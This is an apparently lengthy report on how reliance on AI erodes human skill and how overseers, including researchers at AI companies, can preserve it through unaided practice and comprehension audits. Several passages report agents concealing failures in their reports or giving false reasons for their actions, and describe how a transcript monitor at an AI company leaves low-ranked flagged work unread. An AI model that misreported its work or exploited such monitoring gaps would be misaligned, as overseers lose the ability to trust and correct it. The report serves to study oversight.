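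Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who never struggle alone do not find out what they are capable of. They did not measure this, and the evidence from other experiments is mixed. In Fischer and colleagues' experiment, students who had to wait for the tutor became more confident without doing clearly better than students with no tutor. But Contractor and Reyes's students judged the AI's effect on their scores quite accurately once they had used it, while students who had not used it expected a gain about five times too large. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers with AI correctly reported learning less than those without it. Many people seem to know that they are learning less and ask anyway, like the chess players who kept pressing the button.

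Wu and colleagues tried to predict people's final unaided performance from how well they did while help was available. The predictions were too high for people who had asked for help and too low for those who had not. A manager who judges engineers by what they produce with AI would probably make the same mistake.

### From learners to experienced overseers

None of these experiments followed experts for years, so they cannot show how fast an established skill fades. The studies of pilots and endoscopists are better evidence on that, despite their weaker designs. But experts often have to learn new skills too. As Fan notes, an experienced programmer who takes up an unfamiliar library is still forming her skill in it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers with at least seven years of experience also scored lower on average if they had access to AI. Someone who oversees AI research will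 keep meeting methods that are new to her. If she always has the AI handle them, she may keep her old expertise but find that it applies to less and less of her work.

The tests also differ from oversight. Participants mostly solved problems or recalled what they had learned, and none had to catch an AI's mistakes in real work. Shen and Tamkin's questions on finding errors come closest. In the fraction and logic-puzzle experiments the AI gave only correct answers, so participants had no chance to practise doubting it. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to reduce learning more than the chatbot they used, because a user who doesn't need to write careful questions does even less of the thinking. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

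These results change the calculation of how much an engineer should work unaided. The simple model of her practice, in which the best share of cases to do alone was 28 percent when errors were frequent, assumed she learns nothing from the cases the AI handles. If she learns a tenth as much from each of those as from an unaided case, the best share falls to about 20 percent. If she learns a quarter as much, it falls to about 5 percent, and if she learns half as much, she doesn't need to do any cases alone.

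How someone uses the AI could matter more than how often they decline to use it. The programmers who asked about concepts or questioned the AI's code seem to have learned about as much as those without AI. Those who delegated the work scored 33 percent on the quiz, but they may have learned very little, since some of that score probably came from guessing and general knowledge of Python. But nobody has shown that delegators who switched to asking questions would learn as much as the people who chose to ask them.

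Fan proposes randomly varying whether an AI gives people answers, hints or feedback and, with their consent, linking records of how they use it to tests of what they can do without it. An AI company could try this with its own engineers over a year or more, testing them on code with planted errors.

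## Ways to hold back and what they cost

An engineer who decides to hold back still has to settle which work to do without the AI, when she may ask it for help, and who makes sure she keeps to the plan. Researchers have proposed many arrangements but tested few of them for longer than an hour or two. Most of the evidence comes from short experiments on when people see an AI's answer and what they have to do before seeing it.

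### Trying first, then asking

The engineer with the failing service plans to spend an hour looking for the fault herself before she asks the AI. This gives her practice in searching, including guessing at a cause and noticing when the guess is wrong. Experiments on waiting have had mixed results. It was associated with more improvement in the logic puzzles that Wu and colleagues set, but it did not help the Berlin students who had an AI tutor.

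The benefit may depend on how much time people have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to decide a civic question using a set of documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and defend their decision in an essay. They randomly assigned each participant 10 or 30 minutes, and access to a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

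| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Memory of the documents, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes did better if they began alone. No two of the 30-minute groups differ in essay score by more than chance could explain, but the two that began alone averaged about 1.2 points more than the two that began with AI, a gap nearly three times its standard error. People who asked the chatbot late also wrote less one-sided essays than people who never asked it, though both made about the same number of arguments.

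So the engineer should ask the AI at once if customers cannot use the service, and spend the hour working alone only on faults that can wait. The arrangement fails if her team never has time to spare, or if she spends the hour waiting until she is allowed to ask. Zhi and colleagues did not test anyone on a later task, so they do not know whether the people who began alone kept any skill.

### Judging before seeing the AI's judgement

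A person who mainly checks work, such as a doctor reading a scan or an engineer reviewing code, can write down her verdict and her confidence in it before she looks at the AI's. This keeps her judgement independent, so she can learn something from a disagreement with the AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it because it prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and leaves a record that others can review.

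In an early test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals and picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to either decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. Psychologists call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think before accepting an answer.

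When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people who faced an obstacle. The first group picked the right ingredient 8 percent of the time and the second group 27 percent, while people with no AI did so 49 percent of the time. The obstacles therefore restored slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. They did not reduce accuracy across all the questions, which was 57 percent with obstacles and 56 percent when people saw the suggestion immediately.

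One of the obstacles was the same kind of button that slowed the chess players' learning. People can be more careful when they have to press a button for advice than when it appears automatically, but still learn less than they would without the button.

Later evidence from medicine is less favourable to judging first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors written cases based on real patients and randomly assigned them to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after forming a view. Graders marked the suggested diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Doctors scored 75 percent alone, 82 percent when they consulted the AI afterwards, and 85 percent when they consulted it first. The three-point difference could be due to chance, but doctors who consulted the AI first also scored 8.9 points higher on the final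 diagnosis and next steps, which is less likely to be due to chance.

The AI may have caused part of this gap. Doctors who made their own diagnoses first pasted them into the chat along with the case. The AI was told to analyse the case independently before considering those diagnoses, but in a sample of 29 cases, its list included all three of them 48 percent of the time. When it had not seen a doctor's answers, its list matched all three in 3 percent of cases. Doctors who wanted a second opinion were therefore partly getting their own opinion repeated. They could avoid this by giving the AI only the case and keeping their answers out of the chat until it had responded.

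People may also abandon a first judgement as soon as they see the AI's. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who assessed mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A hospital could ask doctors to point to evidence in the image before they revise a judgement.

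Another kind of obstacle is a question people must answer before they accept the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task feel harder, and adding the "what if" question did not help. Yet participants considered the "what if" question more helpful, so an organisation that chooses safeguards by popularity may choose a less effective one.

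These experiments studied automation bias. None tested whether weeks of judging first, or answering such questions, make people better at doing the work without AI.

### Hints without answers

An organisation can set up its AI to ask questions and give hints instead of solutions. The user still has to finish the reasoning, so she practises solving problems even when she cannot start alone. The best evidence is the Turkish experiment, where hints designed by teachers did no detectable harm.

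An ordinary model told to help sparingly may not behave like that tutor. Teo and colleagues told models to step in only if truly necessary, and the instruction changed their behaviour little. GPT-5.2 interrupted 98 percent of the time on problems that the simulated student would have solved alone. When models could see the student's complete attempt and whether the answer was right, they stepped in on fewer than 3 percent of the problems the student had solved. Having the AI wait for a finished attempt before it offers a hint may therefore work better.

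Hints also fail when the user can get the full answer from another AI. An experienced engineer may need so little help that even a hint gives the answer away. For example, "Look at the connection limit" may be enough to tell her what is wrong, while a beginner would still have to work it out.

### Real cases without AI

Software could pick one case in ten at random and hide the AI's advice on it. If people chose which cases to do without AI, they would probably pick the easy ones. Random selection also lets the employer fairly compare results with and without AI. People practice the whole job this way, including gathering the evidence and taking responsibility for the decision, so it is the closest preparation for an outage.

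Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, but they report no trial of this. The closest evidence is mixed. Frequent unaided work did not prevent the fall in detection at the Polish centres, but pilots who often flew by hand flew better.

Random selection will also pick some cases where a mistake would be dangerous. A hospital could exclude those, or have the AI follow each case silently and interrupt only if the patient appears to be at risk. But a doctor who knows that the AI will interrupt her may stop looking as carefully.

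### Past cases and simulations

Overseers can practise on cases whose answers are already known. They work through each case alone and commit to an answer before seeing the correct one and the AI's. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters, in which the person or AI being tested decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to name a diagnosis. The encounters were designed to compare AI with doctors, but a hospital could use the same format for training.

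Past cases are especially good for practising error detection, because the trainer can choose ones the AI got wrong. If an AI makes a catchable error in 2 percent of its work, an overseer has to review about 1,000 live cases to see 20 errors, while a training set can include 20 in its first 100 cases. A person who trains only on sets like this may come to suspect too much of the AI's ordinary work, so she also needs some practice at the real error rate.

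The exercises fail if they differ too much from the job. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, a written case doesn't require staff to deal with a frightened person, and last year's AI errors may not resemble this year's. Staff may also take the exercise less seriously when a mistake can't hurt anyone.

### A group that works without AI

An organisation can have some of its staff work without AI and rotate who does so. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The aim is to always have somebody in practice, which protects the organisation more than any one employee. The unassisted group's results also show what the staff can do without AI.

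How often people rotate may matter as much as how much they practise. Suppose everyone spends a tenth of their time working without AI, and skill halves after six and a half months without practice, the estimate for accuracy in physical tasks. People who work unaided for one month in ten would lose about 62 percent of their skill in the nine months between turns, while those who do so one day in ten would lose less than 5 percent. Mental skills may fade at a different rate, but shorter gaps should still preserve more skill. Longer turns make sense mainly for work that takes weeks to finish.

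The arrangement fails if the unaided group quietly uses AI-written work from colleagues, or if a turn in the group looks bad on an employee's record. Mitchell and colleagues advise employers to drop targets for the volume of output because they penalize careful checking.

### Access after an unaided test

To prevent never-skilling, an employer or school could withhold AI until a trainee passes a test without it. One experiment suggests that beginners lose little by waiting, though it found no clear benefit either. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports on a course in mathematical proof in which 75 randomly chosen students got access to AI earlier than the other 78. Earlier access raised homework marks. On an exam without AI, students with earlier access averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a difference that could be due to chance. About a fifth of the students with earlier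 access had no recorded use of the AI during the period when only they had it, which would have made any effect look smaller.

The small study of Polish trainee endoscopists suggests that a delay could even be a mistake in some fields. Employers should check whether a delay helps their own trainees before making it compulsory.

A trainee who passes may also forget the skill later, or use the AI for work the test did not cover. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, argue that professionals often fail to notice when a task has moved beyond what they can evaluate. They gave language models a profile of the user's strong and weak fields. For a user specialising in language technology, the models added cautions to one of 30 questions on computing and to all 30 on medicine and law. This shows that software can treat the same person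 differently in different fields, but they did not test whether this improves people's decisions. An employer could apply the idea by testing and retesting people separately in each field.

### Why rules may work better than willpower

Each decision to ask the AI is easy to defend, because the answer is useful today and one missed hour of practice makes almost no difference to anyone's skill. A person who decides case by case can therefore ask every time without ever deciding to give up the skill.

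The chess players kept pressing a button they knew was hurting their training, and the people Wu and colleagues studied asked more often when help was easier to get. Neither experiment compared a rule with a personal resolution, but both suggest that how easy it is to ask affects behaviour more than good intentions do.

A rule also does not depend on the overseer noticing that she needs it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotations and planted errors keep working even when her judgement has declined. And if the whole team has to work without the AI on Tuesday mornings, nobody looks slow for doing so.

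Switching the AI off by default for certain tasks is usually better than banning it. Staff could turn it on with a button in an emergency, and the system could record each use. AI companies could build similar defaults into comprehension audits and waiting periods. Managers might use the records to judge staff, who would then learn to produce good-looking records. An employer could reduce this risk by reporting only team averages to managers.

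### What a patient could lose

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system and individual physicians worked through simulated cases, asking for information and ordering tests before naming a diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO was right on 83 percent of 304 very hard cases. Physicians were right on 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent.

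At those rates, a doctor who diagnosed 100 emergency patients alone would get 33 fewer right than the AI. With 100 very hard cases, she would get 47 fewer right. The real loss is probably smaller, because doctors in a hospital can call a specialist and often correct a wrong first diagnosis before it does harm. The simulation did not measure treatment or what happened to patients, and Microsoft has not yet run its planned hospital study. But simulation does not explain the whole gap. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an earlier study in *Science* in which an AI model also diagnosed real patients better than doctors did.

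A doctor who declines the AI's advice can still use every other source, including the textbooks and online references that produced the 14-point gain. The patient's care should suffer as little as the exercise allows.

Practising on past cases instead of live patients avoids most of the harm from working without AI. Suppose an emergency doctor wants to practise on 100 cases a year without AI. If all 100 are live patients, she can expect to miss 33 diagnoses that the AI would have got right. If 90 are past cases and ten are live patients, she can expect to miss about three among the live patients.

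Working through past cases takes up the doctor's time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who judged first and then consulted the AI took about eleven and a half minutes per case. At that rate, a hundred past cases would take around 19 hours, or 35 minutes for each of the 33 diagnoses saved. Even if she learned only half as much from a past case as from a live one and had to do 200, she would spend about 70 minutes per diagnosis. Few hospitals have another way to gain correct diagnoses for so little of a doctor's time.

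She can also practise on live patients if she forms her own view and then consults the AI before treating anyone. The only added risk to the patient comes from consulting the AI second instead of first, which made a difference of three points on the overall score and 8.9 on the final diagnosis and next steps in Everett and colleagues' trial. Hiding her answer from the AI might reduce that risk further.

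### Who should pay for practice

A patient with chest pain has not agreed to help a doctor maintain their skills, and could reasonably object to a worse diagnosis for the benefit of other patients. Hospitals already let trainees treat patients so that there will be experienced doctors later, but a supervisor steps in when a trainee makes a mistake. A doctor who practises with the AI switched off gives up that protection.

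The benefit to later patients would have to be large to justify this. The doctor who handles 100 of her 1,000 emergency patients alone gets 33 more diagnoses wrong than the AI would have. The AI is wrong on 180 of the other 900, and if her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she could get 85 of those right. To make up for the 33 diagnoses, her practice would have to raise the share of those 85 errors that she catches by 39 percentage points. She and the AI will often find the same cases hard, which makes the target harder to reach. Practising on past cases could provide much of the improvement without the extra misdiagnoses, so the objection succeeds against routine live practice wherever the AI is this far ahead. It is much weaker where the gap is small or a mistake is easy to correct.

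Clients and employers can object too, because a firm that holds back competes with firms that do not. For steady work, the share of output lost can never exceed the share of time spent working without AI. If AI makes an employee m times as productive and she works without it for a share x of her time, her output falls by a fraction x(1 − 1/m) compared with always using it. If she works without it a tenth of the time, the loss is 5 percent when AI doubles her output and 9 percent when AI multiplies it by ten.

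A firm can recover a loss of that size if its staff catch expensive errors or keep working through an outage, but not if the errors mostly hurt other people or the first firm to finish takes the whole market. In those cases, a firm that holds back alone may lose business to less careful rivals, so a rule for the whole industry makes more sense. US airlines all have to train their pilots in manual flying, so none of them gains an advantage by leaving it out.

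### Skills that deserve to disappear

People who defend an old skill, such as managing a computer's memory by hand, may only be defending the effort they put into it, and that objection is right about many skills. A skill is worth protecting for oversight if it helps people catch serious errors that no easier check would find. It may also be worth keeping for use during an outage, or because people need it to learn something else. A second program checks a spreadsheet better than mental arithmetic does, but someone with a rough sense of what the total should be can still catch a misplaced decimal point.

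Mitchell and colleagues consider the related objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines and autocomplete. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions. That is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't rule out that they will adapt.

They also consider the claim that better alignment will make oversight obsolete, and reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They warn that because developers partly train AI on human approval, tired or unskilled overseers may teach it to produce work that is easy to approve rather than right. Letting oversight skills lapse too early could therefore delay the trustworthy AI that would make them unnecessary.

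An organisation that is unsure whether it will still need a skill can let most people drop it while a few keep it. This makes the skill easier to bring back, as with celestial navigation.

Another objection is that AI can teach people as well as replace them, as it did in the experiments where students learned more with it. But people can hold back and still learn with AI. It can choose past cases for a doctor, play the patient, and explain afterwards what she missed. Holding back only requires the AI to withhold its answer until she has given her own.

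### When a person makes a better AI worse

If the AI is much better than the doctor, her involvement may lower the quality of the final decision. Yang and Ma cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, especially in decisions where one is much better than the other. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored 87 percent, slightly above both groups of doctors who used it, though the difference could be due to chance.

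In the MAI-DxO figures, the AI gets 20 of 100 typical emergency cases wrong. If a doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she would be right in about nine of those 20 and wrong in about 42 of the 80 that the AI gets right. If she corrects half of the nine, she can wrongly overrule the AI in only four of the 42 before the two of them do worse than the AI alone. More practice therefore helps her only if she also learns from it when to doubt her own diagnosis.

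Both effects appear in mammography. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared pairs of human readers with pairs in which an AI read first and a person second. Final accuracy was 80.8 percent with the AI and 85.0 percent with two people, because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen. Second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first reading when it came from the AI rather than a person. But they also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

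A hospital can benefit from a doctor's doubts without letting her overrule the AI on her own. When she disagrees with it, she could order another test or send the case to a colleague who has not seen either opinion. This takes time. In one screening trial cited in the same study, an AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection stayed about as good, but 38 percent more cases went to arbitration. The doctor also still needs enough skill to question the right cases. The hospital can check this by recording how often the AI was wrong in the cases she questions.

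## AI company researchers who oversee AI with AI

A hospital can often find out later whether its AI was right, from a biopsy or from whether the patient recovers. Researchers at an AI company may have no such result to check against. Suppose the engineer's failing service trains her company's next model, and the AI she can consult wrote most of the service's code. If she asks it what went wrong, it will be reviewing its own work.

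The AI's answer may well be right, but it is not an independent check, because an AI that misunderstood a requirement when it wrote the code will probably misunderstand it again when it explains the code. Its explanation may also be misleading. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures in their reports or gave reasons that had not driven their actions. To find out whether the explanation is wrong, the engineer has to read the code or the logs herself.

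Mistakes in this work can also spread further than a missed adenoma, which harms one patient. A flaw in training code may become part of the next model, which then writes and reviews more code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the company may never detect such a flaw, and that removing it means retraining the model.

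### How much of the work AI does

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. In May, the company had reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of accepted code. Neither figure indicates who decided what the code should do.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a broader measure. The company estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it entirely without people. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person can supervise and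 approve work in this sense without understanding it.

Anthropic relied on Claude even to make this estimate. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on the measurements, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI had done.

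The same report describes how Anthropic monitors its agents. One system checks actions before agents take them, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People read the 50 or so it ranks highest, about one in 2,000, so if it ranks a dangerous transcript 51st, nobody may read it. Choosing 50 at random would avoid depending on the ranking, but readers would have a 95 percent chance of seeing a problem that affects 6 percent of flagged transcripts and only a 5 percent chance of seeing one that affects one in a thousand.

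OpenAI reports a similar change. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) gives the company's estimate that agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) adds that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Those are the most important decisions, but people may find it hard to judge a result if they don't know how the agents produced it.

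Overseers also have less time to get to know each model. In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the speedup to help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

### Researchers who no longer read the code

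Some of the people doing this work say they no longer follow it closely. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop the Lean proof checker, wrote in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models, and that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher known as roon posted on X that staff had little choice but to have a second copy of Astra, the company's model, read what the first had produced. He thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

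In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic's account of AI-driven research, one employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", a remark that Bodkin and colleagues quote. Anthropic also predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

It is easy to read too much into other statements. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told MIT Technology Review that "nobody really edits code all the time anymore", according to the news site Hvylya. But someone who stops editing code can still read it carefully. Willison (2026) quotes Karel D'Oosterlinck of OpenAI, who let the coding agent Codex set up an experiment and choose many of its settings. D'Oosterlinck wrote that he could not have made those choices without much more effort, which is different from being unable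 to make them.

A few remarks cannot show how common this is, and none of these researchers were tested on what they could still do. But Selsam was warning about AI, while D'Oosterlinck was describing how well it had worked for him, so they are unlikely to have had the same reason to exaggerate. Their remarks are good evidence that some researchers read less code than before, and weaker evidence that they have lost the ability to read it. If they learned to program before AI, that ability may take months or years to fade. Shen and Tamkin's experiment with an unfamiliar programming library suggests that new colleagues may never acquire it.

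The companies may soon give people even less reason to read. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption in July 2026 and wrote that Anthropic was on step 3 and "pushing toward 4". On step 3, people check on agents only when something seems wrong. On step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands run at once. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither step includes a check that people understand the results.

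### An oral examination without AI

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which outside experts question researchers about work they did with AI. Each audit covers a "contribution", a piece of research or engineering that changes the company's products or beliefs and that a person or team is responsible for. It might be a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. Even if hundreds of agents worked on it, whoever directed them and accepted the result has to answer for all of it.

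The auditors first spend about two weeks learning how the company works, then follow its projects and choose which contributions to examine. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team that produces three times as much code while its reviewers write fewer comments per line. They prepare without telling the team. Once they decide to go ahead, they give too little notice for the team to learn what it should already have known.

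The meeting resembles a thesis defence and lasts up to about 90 minutes. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. Team members may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or produce answers. They must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work. For each important aspect of the contribution, at least one team member must be able to answer the auditors' questions.

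How much they must know depends on the subject:

| Tier | What it covers | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, how the team did the work | Thorough knowledge |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Good knowledge and evidence of proper care |
| Limited | Workings inside the model, root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

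The third tier addresses the objection that nobody fully understands modern AI models. It requires a researcher to explain the code that trained a model, but not why the model behaves as it does.

The auditors then give one of three grades. A team passes if its understanding is adequate throughout. It gets a conditional pass if it has gaps in a less important area, which it must close by a deadline. It fails if it has a critical gap or a pattern of weak answers about something central. After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team understands it.

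After repeated failures, the company suspends the unit's authority to release anything, withdraws affected releases and adds safeguards. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force while the board decides. The company must not punish individuals or mark them down in performance reviews, since people who fear punishment have more reason to hide what they don't know.

In a fictional example, which Claude drafted and the researchers edited, a team has built software that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team leader describes the design well and is sure that the software excludes runs that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where the code does this, a colleague finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. The software could therefore promote a version because of scores on tests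 it never took. Nobody knows whether this has happened, so the team fails the audit, even though every change to the code had passed human review.

In a second example, an engineer gets a strange test result, repeats the test and reports only the normal second result, although he cannot justify leaving out the first. He passes the audit, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because he understands what he did and can see the problem when the auditor raises it. A team can therefore pass with bad work, because the audit measures whether people understand what they have approved, not whether they would have caught a mistake in it. Measuring understanding is still useful for oversight, and a company could plant errors to measure whether people catch them, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

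The audits do not require anyone to work without AI, so a researcher could let Claude write everything and then study the result until she understood it. This makes them a useful test of whether unaided practice is necessary. If teams that never work without AI keep passing and keep finding planted errors, the case for requiring it weakens. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make people more careful, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

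### What the audits would cost and could miss

No company has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take two auditors about three months. They estimate that the pilot would take around 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, or about seven staff hours per audit.

They chose 22 because that many random audits have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure if a tenth of contributions would fail. If a quarter would fail, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding one. But finding a failure is much easier than measuring how common failures are. A company that found one failure in 17 audits could have a true failure rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 29 percent.

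If the pilot found no gaps in the staff's understanding, nobody could tell whether there were none or the audit was too weak to find them. Bodkin and colleagues admit this, and also that their grading rules are untested. Few people are qualified to be auditors, and those who are may depend on the AI companies for access or income. That dependence and the auditors' own use of AI are probably the two largest risks to the method. Auditors are allowed to prepare with AI as long as they end up understanding the work themselves. But if they and the team both learned the code from the same model, they could all misunderstand it in the same way and not notice.

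A company can also limit what the public learns. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted. Comprehension audits might need a similar arrangement.

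### Code review in open-source projects

Because AI companies don't publish records of how their staff review code, Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted pull requests, each of which is a proposed change that other people can review before it is added to the program.

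By the last quarter, 17 percent of pull requests contained traces of AI, such as a label left by a coding agent. The true share is higher, because many tools leave no trace. The typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code as in early 2024.

At least one person other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without detected AI, the same as before. The rate for those with AI was usually about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more active contributors. Human review fell most clearly for accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, from about half of those changes in 2024 to less than 30 percent by 2026. In projects that were active throughout, it fell only to about 40 percent.

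By June 2026, the number of reviewer comments per line of code had fallen to 36 percent of its early 2024 level for changes with detected AI and to 46 percent for the rest. Since people were submitting far more code, reviewers may have been writing roughly as many comments in total as before. That would fit the worry that the volume of AI's work will overwhelm oversight well before the work becomes too difficult for experts to follow.

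But comments are a crude measure of attention, since reviewers comment less on clean code. The researchers also counted lines in automatically generated files. The rate fell by more than half even for changes without detected AI, so either much of that code also came from AI or something else changed. Bodkin and colleagues warn that neither stable nor falling figures prove whether understanding is good or bad. They intend the figures to help auditors decide where to look. Public projects also differ from AI companies, which have their own rules and incentives for review.

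### How much understanding is enough

Comprehension audits build on a proposal by Lin and colleagues (2026) for a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold". Bodkin and colleagues describe this as the level of understanding below which people still approve the AI's work, but their approval is no longer meaningful oversight. Lin and colleagues propose testing people periodically without AI and having institutions act when people fall below the threshold. They leave open how to do this at an AI company, and the audits are an attempt to supply a procedure.

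There is probably no single threshold of understanding that human reviewers need. Suppose an engineer reads 300 randomly chosen AI-written changes, and 1 percent of all changes contain a serious flaw. If she would notice half of these flaws, she has a 78 percent chance of finding at least one. If her skill fades until she would notice only a tenth, her chance is 26 percent. The chance falls gradually in between, and her reading never suddenly becomes worthless. To have a 90 percent chance, she would need to notice 76 percent of flaws, or 38 percent if she read 600 changes. The level of understanding a company needs therefore depends on how common the flaws are and how much its people read.

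A company may still want to set a minimum, as aviation regulators do for pilots, because a fixed standard is easier to enforce. It would have to revise the standard when a new model made different mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues are more concerned with how supervising agents affects people. Someone who works with an agent has to do her own task while also approving the agent's actions, judging whether they are safe and foreseeing their consequences. After many requests for approval, she stops reading them closely. Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They recommend that outputs be checked by someone who does not benefit from their approval. Few researchers at AI companies meet that condition, since the person who reviews an agent's experiment is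 often the one who hopes it will work.

They also suggest signs that an employer could watch for. A reviewer may be losing concentration if she spends less and less time on each decision but approves as many as before, or if she no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. If she also misses planted errors, the employer could give her a break, different work or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy these measures without paying more attention.

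An AI company might prefer to build tools that explain the agents' work better. Mitchell and colleagues agree that such tools help, but argue that an explanation can be wrong, can make people trust a system too much, and only helps people who still have the skill to evaluate it. Their position paper draws its evidence mostly from other settings, so it does not show how far skills have declined at any AI company, but it does explain why even conscientious staff would be expected to make statements like those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

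### Waiting before using a new model

Some AI companies and researchers propose delaying the use of new models inside the companies that make them. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced an experiment in which the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning research that makes AI more powerful. In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project had proposed that the US government require a delay before any company uses a new model for AI research and development, and that it limit the computing power used for capabilities research.

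Both are meant to slow AI development. Amodei had called in September for a slower pace so that safety measures could catch up. In October, Bodkin and colleagues reviewed pacing proposals, including the one by Lifland and colleagues, and found none that depended on evidence that staff understand what they are building.

The delays would probably do little for anyone's unaided performance. While researchers wait for the new model, they can keep using the old one, which already writes most of their code, so they get no more practice doing the work themselves than before.

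A company could use the wait for practice by having staff work without any AI. If it finished a new model every three months, two weeks without AI for each one would take up about 15 percent of staff's working time. An hour or two without AI every day would take about as much time, but should preserve more skill because the gaps between practice would be shorter, as they are when staff take turns working without AI.

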